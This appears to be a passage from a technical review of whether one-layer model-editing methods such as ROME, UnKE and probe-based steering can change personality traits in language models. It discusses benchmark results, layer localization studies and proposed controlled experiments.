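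1. At the last token of the question, gradient descent finds the change to the hidden vector in layer 7 that would make the full answer likely.
2. UnKE then retrains that entire layer, including its attention block, to produce the new vector there. Two further terms in the training loss keep the layer's output on sampled ordinary text, and at the earlier tokens of the question, close to what it was.

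Unlike ROME's key, a key read at the end of the question can depend on everything the user has asked, including the relation.

The study tested UnKE on UnKEBench, its own benchmark of 1,000 long answers. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B-chat. Text overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the target's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The last column shows how accurately the model answered short questions about details in the text.

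| Method | Text overlap, same question | Text overlap, reworded question | Correct details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| Text placed in the prompt | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

A model edited with UnKE reproduced the target almost word for word when asked the question used in the edit, and it did much better on reworded questions than models edited with ROME or MEMIT. But the edited model scored only 42.5 on details from a text it could recite. When the text was in the prompt, the model scored 94.6, although it rarely repeated the wording.

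The same gap would matter for personality, because an UnKE edit could make a model recite a gloomy 42-token opinion about the town of Arras without making it gloomier about anything else. Mao and colleagues' opinions would be suitable edit targets for testing this, and a classifier could score the edited model's answers about other towns.

UnKE also affected unrelated knowledge more than ROME did. On the factual benchmark KEBench, UnKE's accuracy on unrelated questions about the subject was 90.4%, compared with 96.8% for ROME. For questions about the object, it was 68.8%, compared with 76.8% for ROME.

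Later editors split a long target into chunks. AnyEdit edits the chunks in order. According to *ManiEdit* (2026), the key for each chunk comes from the last token of the chunk before it, so no single vector has to determine the whole text. *AnyEdit* (2025) reports better results than every earlier editor it tested, including on reworded questions, where text overlap rose by 56% on Llama-3-8B. *μKE* (2025) also accounts for how later parts of a text depend on earlier ones.

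These refinements don't consistently improve generalisation. When *μKE* applied its own method and AnyEdit's on top of UnKE, both did worse than plain UnKE on UnKEBench's reworded questions. The suggested reason is that they fit the original question too closely. *ManiEdit* also calls chunk-by-chunk editing imprecise. In a more recent comparison on Qwen2.5, *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports average UnKEBench scores of 50.0 for AnyEdit, 48.8 for UnKE and 50.4 for AlphaEdit, which was not designed for long texts.

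For a trait, the target could be a complete reply with the right tone, reasoning and warmth, which would specify much more than "factual" does. However, UnKE ties the reply to the end of one question, so covering ordinary conversation would require many questions, each with its own reply, and the data would then look much like a fine-tuning dataset. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) found that well-configured fine-tuning beats the specialised editors on long texts. Its average lead grew from 6.78% to 10.80% as the number of texts edited together increased.

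## Are traits too widely distributed for a one-layer edit?

Another explanation for the weak results concerns where a trait sits in the model. A fact about the Space Needle might fit into one layer, but a trait affects everything a model writes and so presumably involves much more of the network. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model encodes a trait across many neurons and layers.
2. A one-layer edit changes only a small part of these.
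3. Therefore, a one-layer edit can't change the trait.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that changing a trait requires changing most of the places that encode it. This isn't obvious, because a small part of a system can affect the whole, as a thermostat changes the temperature of every room.

Taken literally, the conclusion also conflicts with PALETTE's results, where editing a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B with r-ROME raised its Thinking score from 0.365 to 0.620. A more defensible claim is that one-layer edits are bound to be weak because traits are spread out.

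### Reading a personality layer by layer

In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked for personality inside 11 open-weight models using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from a model's hidden vector. If a probe predicts well, the vector contains information about the label.

They took topics from PersonalityEdit and instructed each model to answer with a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable personality. At every layer, a linear probe then had to predict the requested personality from the vector at the end of the prompt. They scored the probes by

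V-information = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y without the hidden vector R, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains when the probe can use it. These are average scores for groups of four layers.

| Model | Layers 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.417 | 0.881 | 1.044 | 1.098 | 1.100 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.452 | 0.873 | 1.014 | 1.088 | 1.096 |
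| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.566 | 0.931 | 1.042 | 1.081 | 1.097 |
| GPT-J | 0.250 | 0.894 | 0.944 | 1.027 | 1.051 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that most models begin to encode personality in about layers 5 to 12, after which the information stabilises. But the plateau largely reflects the upper limit of the score. Once a probe is almost always right, its score can't rise much further, even if later layers add information. With three equally common labels, the limit is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.099. (The printed formula uses base-2 logarithms, which would make the limit 1.585, but the scores fit natural logarithms.)

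This supports the first premise in one sense, because a probe can read the requested personality in every layer from the middle upwards. But it doesn't show that each of those layers stores a share of the trait. The residual stream carries information forward, so information added at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20 even if the layers in between do nothing with it.

A probe can also succeed by detecting the instruction, because the prompts themselves request the personality. It could detect the request "be neurotic" in the vectors at the end of the prompt even if the model isn't neurotic. It would be more informative to give the same neutral prompts to a model before and after personality training and see where its vectors change.

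### Moving a vector across the boundary

Ju and colleagues also turned the probes into an editor, which leaves the weights alone. For each token the model generates, it goes through the layers and checks what the probe predicts. If the prediction isn't the target personality, it shifts the hidden vector R by

Δ = (L − b − wᵀR) w / ‖w‖²

where w and b are the probe's weights and bias for the target, and L is the score at which the probe gives the target a chosen probability. Suppose w is (3, 4), b is 0, R is (1, 0) and L is 8. The probe's score for R is 3, so the shift has to add 5. It is 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), and the new vector, (1.6, 0.8), has a score of 8.

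The test was hard because the prompt requested one personality while the edit aimed at another. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the edits succeeded in 44.33% of cases on average across the six possible conversions, as measured by the RoBERTa classifier used for PersonalityEdit. In-context editing scored 32.66% and MEND 30.28%.

A model that always sounded extraverted would succeed on two of the six conversions and score 33%. MEND seems to have produced such a model from Llama-2-7B-chat, with success rates of 97% and 94% on the two conversions to extraversion and 0% on the other four. The improvement to 44% is therefore real but modest.

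General ability declined only slightly. Accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 64.75% to between 63.15% and 63.54% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and hardly changed on the other two models. But responses took about three times as long to generate.

The failures are more informative about the distribution argument than the successes. Conversions from neurotic to agreeable succeeded in only 1.67% to 3.33% of cases, depending on the model, even though the editor had pushed the hidden vectors to the agreeable side of the probe's boundary in every layer where they weren't already there. So vectors that a probe classifies as agreeable don't necessarily produce agreeable text, even when the change covers the whole network.

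Ju and colleagues attribute the difficulty of converting neurotic to agreeable to the distance between their vectors in the middle layers, where extraverted vectors lie between them. But the distance is the same in both directions, and conversions from agreeable to neurotic succeeded in 45% of cases on Llama-2-7B-chat and 49% on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's direction may separate the instructions but have little influence on the model's writing. The RoBERTa classifier may also be biased against labeling any text agreeable.

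### How many neurons does a trait need?

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether every neuron that earlier methods changed is related to personality. Their main comparison is with NPTI, which changes the activity of about 21,000 neurons for each trait and direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that enters the MLP matrix W, and ROME's key comes from the same vector. The model has 14,336 neurons in each layer.

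DPN-LE selects and changes neurons in four steps:

1. For each Big Five trait, the model reads 1,000 questions together with descriptions of people high in the trait, and again with descriptions of people low in it. The experimenter records every neuron's activity at the end of the prompt.
2. For each neuron, the method computes the difference between the two averages. It also computes Cohen's d, which is this difference divided by the neuron's typical variation within each group.
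3. It keeps neurons with a d above 0.8 or below −0.8, provided that their average difference is also among the largest 0.5%.
4. As the model writes, the method adds the average difference, multiplied by a strength setting, to each selected neuron. To lower the trait, it subtracts the same amount.

This leaves about 72 neurons per layer in layers 12 to 31, or roughly 1,420 in total. Zheng and colleagues report a 96.7% reduction compared with NPTI, but that counts only the roughly 711 neurons for one direction. Their formula changes the neurons for both directions whether it raises or lowers the trait, so the reduction is closer to 93%.

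| | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | about 21,000 | about 1,420 |
| Trait score (1–10) | 9.43 | 9.11 |
| Fluency rating (1–10) | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| School mathematics, trait raised | −16.0 points | −10.3 points |
| School mathematics, trait lowered | −40.8 points | −5.1 points |
| General knowledge, trait raised | −5.1 points | −6.2 points |
| General knowledge, trait lowered | −6.5 points | −8.2 points |

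The unedited model scored 75.4% on mathematics and 66.4% on general knowledge. DPN-LE preserved mathematics much better than NPTI, especially when lowering a trait, but it lost slightly more general knowledge despite changing far fewer neurons. A variant that adjusts some of the neurons less strongly lost less than NPTI on both tests.

However, the trait and ability scores don't come from the same edited model. Zheng and colleagues tested general ability at a strength of 0.8, which gave an average trait score of only 8.02 in their separate test of different strengths. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same trait score before measuring the damage. Prompts with personality descriptions written by ChatGPT also beat DPN-LE on trait expression (9.35) and fluency (9.90).

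The most relevant result for the distribution argument is that, in layer 12 alone, between 21% of neurons (for agreeableness) and 41% (for openness) had a Cohen's d beyond 0.8 in either direction. That is 3,000 to 5,800 neurons. Some of them may respond to other differences between the descriptions, such as how pleasant the wording is, but the argument's first premise looks broadly right.

Changing a small fraction of them was enough, though. These are the average scores at a fixed strength of 1.0.

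| Share of neurons selected | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Changing six times as many neurons raised the trait score by only 0.09 and lowered fluency by more than 1.5 points. The study therefore supports the idea that traits are reflected in many neurons, but it undermines the assumption that an edit must change most of them.

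Zheng and colleagues conclude that many of the neurons that NPTI changes are unrelated to personality. But their results show only that a trait can be controlled without changing those neurons, which could still carry information about the trait.

Small interventions may also be too crude to set a trait at a chosen level. In matching real people's answers to a 300-item questionnaire, DPN-LE's total error was 6.75 and NPTI's was 3.50. NPTI had an advantage because it had access to answers from a shorter version of the questionnaire, but the result suggests that pushing a trait to an extreme is easier than reproducing a particular person's profile.

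DPN-LE changes few neurons, but they are spread across 20 of the model's 32 layers, so it can't show whether changing one layer would be enough.

### How small is a one-layer edit?

The second premise is true of the weights. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix W in one layer has about 59 million entries, or 0.7% of the model's 8 billion weights. A rank-one update can alter every entry of W, but a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336 determine the whole change.

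However, counting weights understates an edit's effect on the computation. The edited layer adds its new output to the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer. An edit a third of the way up a 32-layer model can alter the input to about 20 other layers. If a trait depends on many layers that respond to a common signal, changing that signal early could affect them all.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

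Research on facts had already treated where information is stored and where an edit succeeds as separate questions. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to estimate how strongly each layer of GPT-J carried each of 652 facts that the model could output correctly, then applied ROME at nine different layers. If an edit works best where the fact is stored, the layers with strong tracing effects should also have been the easiest to edit.

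They found no relationship between tracing results and edit success. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new object's probability at every tested layer except the last. The 94.7% therefore probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and all the others, and doesn't show that finding the right layer is crucial.

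Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. A change in one layer may then override what the others contribute.

If traits work the same way, a local edit could succeed even if their storage is distributed. But the experiments used short factual prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

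Later work confirms that tracing is a poor guide but suggests that the choice of layer matters more than earlier work implied. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used r-ROME on three models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They tried every layer to find the best one for each edit, then compared the results with those from a single fixed layer for a whole dataset. The fixed layer usually did almost as well. On one set of factual questions, it reached 99.9% accuracy in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100% for the individually chosen layers.

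The gap was wider on WikiBio, whose targets are whole biographical sentences. In GPT-2 XL, the individually chosen layers reached 89.0%, the best fixed layer 82.6%, and the layer chosen by causal tracing only 68.9%. Layer choice may therefore matter more for sentence-length targets, which include most opinions, than for single words.

Datta and colleagues take the existence of such layers as a sign that knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed. Hase and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this inference, because a layer can be a good place to edit even if the model stores the information elsewhere.

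### The layer test on political stances

Cao and colleagues ran the closest available test on opinions. They normally apply ROME at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but for 100 of FOE's stance edits they also tried six other layers. The scores use FOE's scale from 0 to 2, and the last two columns are for questions that call for agreement or disagreement after the edit.

| Layer | Direct question | Paraphrase | Agreement | Disagreement |
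|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

On the direct question, layers 3 to 13 gave almost identical results, and only layer 15 was clearly worse, possibly because attention has already begun to copy information about the politician to later words by that layer. A change made at the politician's name would then come too late to affect all of that information.

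Ju and colleagues probed the same model and found a different pattern. Their probes detect the requested personality more easily in each successive layer up to about layers 12 to 15, where ROME's stance edits start to weaken. The comparison is only suggestive, because a personality instruction is very different from a senator's position. Still, it gives no reason to edit a layer just because a probe does well there.

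The flat scores show only that many layers are equally suitable for a shallow change, because a score of 1 usually means that the model stated the new stance without good evidence. A deeper change might depend more on the layer. The comparison also didn't cover the upper half of the model or the politician's other stances.

### One attention head can be enough

The most direct challenge to the distribution argument is an experiment on truthfulness. Like a trait, truthfulness shows in answers to many different questions. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

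They began with an existing method for finding truthfulness in the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block. The method trains a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads and picks the 16 with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method shifts each chosen head's output by the average difference between that head's outputs for truthful and untruthful answers.

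With this method, the selected heads worked far better than random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the selected heads contain the model's truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then kept the same random heads but trained the vectors to add on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, instead of using average differences. With these trained vectors, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Both did about as well as training small adapters in the attention blocks of all 32 layers, which Wang and Veitch treat as the best achievable result.

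Finally, they trained interventions at 24 randomly chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of the heads matched the result for the whole model, and none of those five had high probing accuracy.

So a failed edit doesn't prove that its location was wrong, because a better-chosen change at the same location may succeed. A poorly chosen change could also explain ROME's weak results on personality. The experiment also shows that changing a single layer can shift a disposition covering hundreds of questions.

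This result is limited as evidence about personality. The other 19 heads did less well, so location still matters. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, and answering trick questions truthfully is a narrower behavior than being warm or anxious in every conversation. The intervention was also larger than "single head" suggests, because the change entered the model through one head but its strength depended on the activity of all 32 heads in that layer.

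### Same rank, different reach

The updates that Wang and Veitch trained have the same rank as a ROME edit. A rank-one adapter adds b aᵀ to a matrix, where b is a column and aᵀ a row of numbers. For any input k, the output changes by

(aᵀk) b

In a rank-one update baᵀ, the vector b determines what the update adds, and a determines how strongly it acts in each context. ROME's update has this form, with b = v∗ − Wk∗ and a = C⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), so aᵀk is the share of the edit that also applies to another key k. Training fits an adapter's a to many examples, whereas ROME computes a from one subject's key and the covariance of keys in ordinary text.

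For example, suppose every key has the form (1, x), where x varies between contexts with an average of zero and an average square of 0.1. The covariance C then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Let the edited subject's key be (1, 1) and a typical key be (1, 0).

| Rank-one update | a | Strength at the edited subject | Strength at a typical key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with C | (0.09, 0.91) | 100% | 9% |
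| ROME without C | (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 50% |
| Adapter trained to act everywhere | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |

All three are rank-one updates to one matrix and have the same effect on the edited subject, but their reach differs by a factor of eleven. ROME avoids the first entry because all contexts share it, but a trait edit would have to use that entry. The middle row resembles PALETTE, whose published settings turn off C.

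The training of b also differs. ROME usually finds its value by making one short answer likely after one prompt. Wang and Veitch trained b on about 490 questions, each with several true and false answers, so the best b had to work for all of them. An adapter trained on a single one-word answer could be as superficial as a ROME edit.

In the FOE experiments, Cao and colleagues added evidence to the target but still used ROME on the same layer and the same politician, without changing the rank of the edit. ROME's success on reasoned multiple choice rose from 32.97% to 73.05% on Llama and from 46.37% to 74.89% on Mistral. The short target was evidently a bigger obstacle to a well-supported stance than the size of the edit.

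These results suggest that the choice of key and target explains ROME's weakness better than rank or the number of layers does. They don't settle the question, because none of the experiments trains a rank-one update in a single layer on a personality trait.

The rank of the update could still limit which traits an edit can produce. A rank-one update adds the same vector in every context, and only its size and sign vary. This may be enough to make a model gloomier in general. It is less clear that it could make a model nervous about crowds, calm in emergencies and cheerful with friends, unless later layers turn that vector into different behavior in each case.

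### What would a fair test hold constant?

Existing comparisons, such as the one between r-ROME and MEMIT, change several things at once, and adapters are usually trained on far more data than ROME uses. A fair test would vary only the key and the target, keeping the same model, layer and MLP matrix and using rank-one updates of equal size.

| | One-word answers as targets | Complete replies as targets |
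|---|---|---|
| a fixed by the subject "I" | Ordinary ROME edit | Changes only the target |
| a trained on many conversations | Changes only the reach | Trained adapter |

All four updates should use the same set of situations, so that the adapter doesn't do better just because it was trained on more of them. The test conversations should be new and include advice and decisions as well as emotional remarks. Comparing fluency and general ability at equal trait scores would also help, which the comparison between DPN-LE and NPTI didn't do.

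The next step would be to spread the most successful update over 2, 5 and 20 layers while keeping its total size the same, and separately to raise its rank in a single layer. If the one-layer version failed and the wider ones worked, that would support the claim that traits are too widely distributed for a one-layer edit. The claim would fail for that trait and model if one layer did as well as 20.

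A simpler experiment, which needs no new training, would take a finished ROME edit, keep b, and replace a with m/‖m‖², where m is the average key in ordinary conversation. The edit would then act with an average strength of 100% across conversations instead of mainly at "I". If the model became more analytical, the original edit's limited reach had been the problem, but if it only began to say "factual" everywhere, the edit had never contained the trait.
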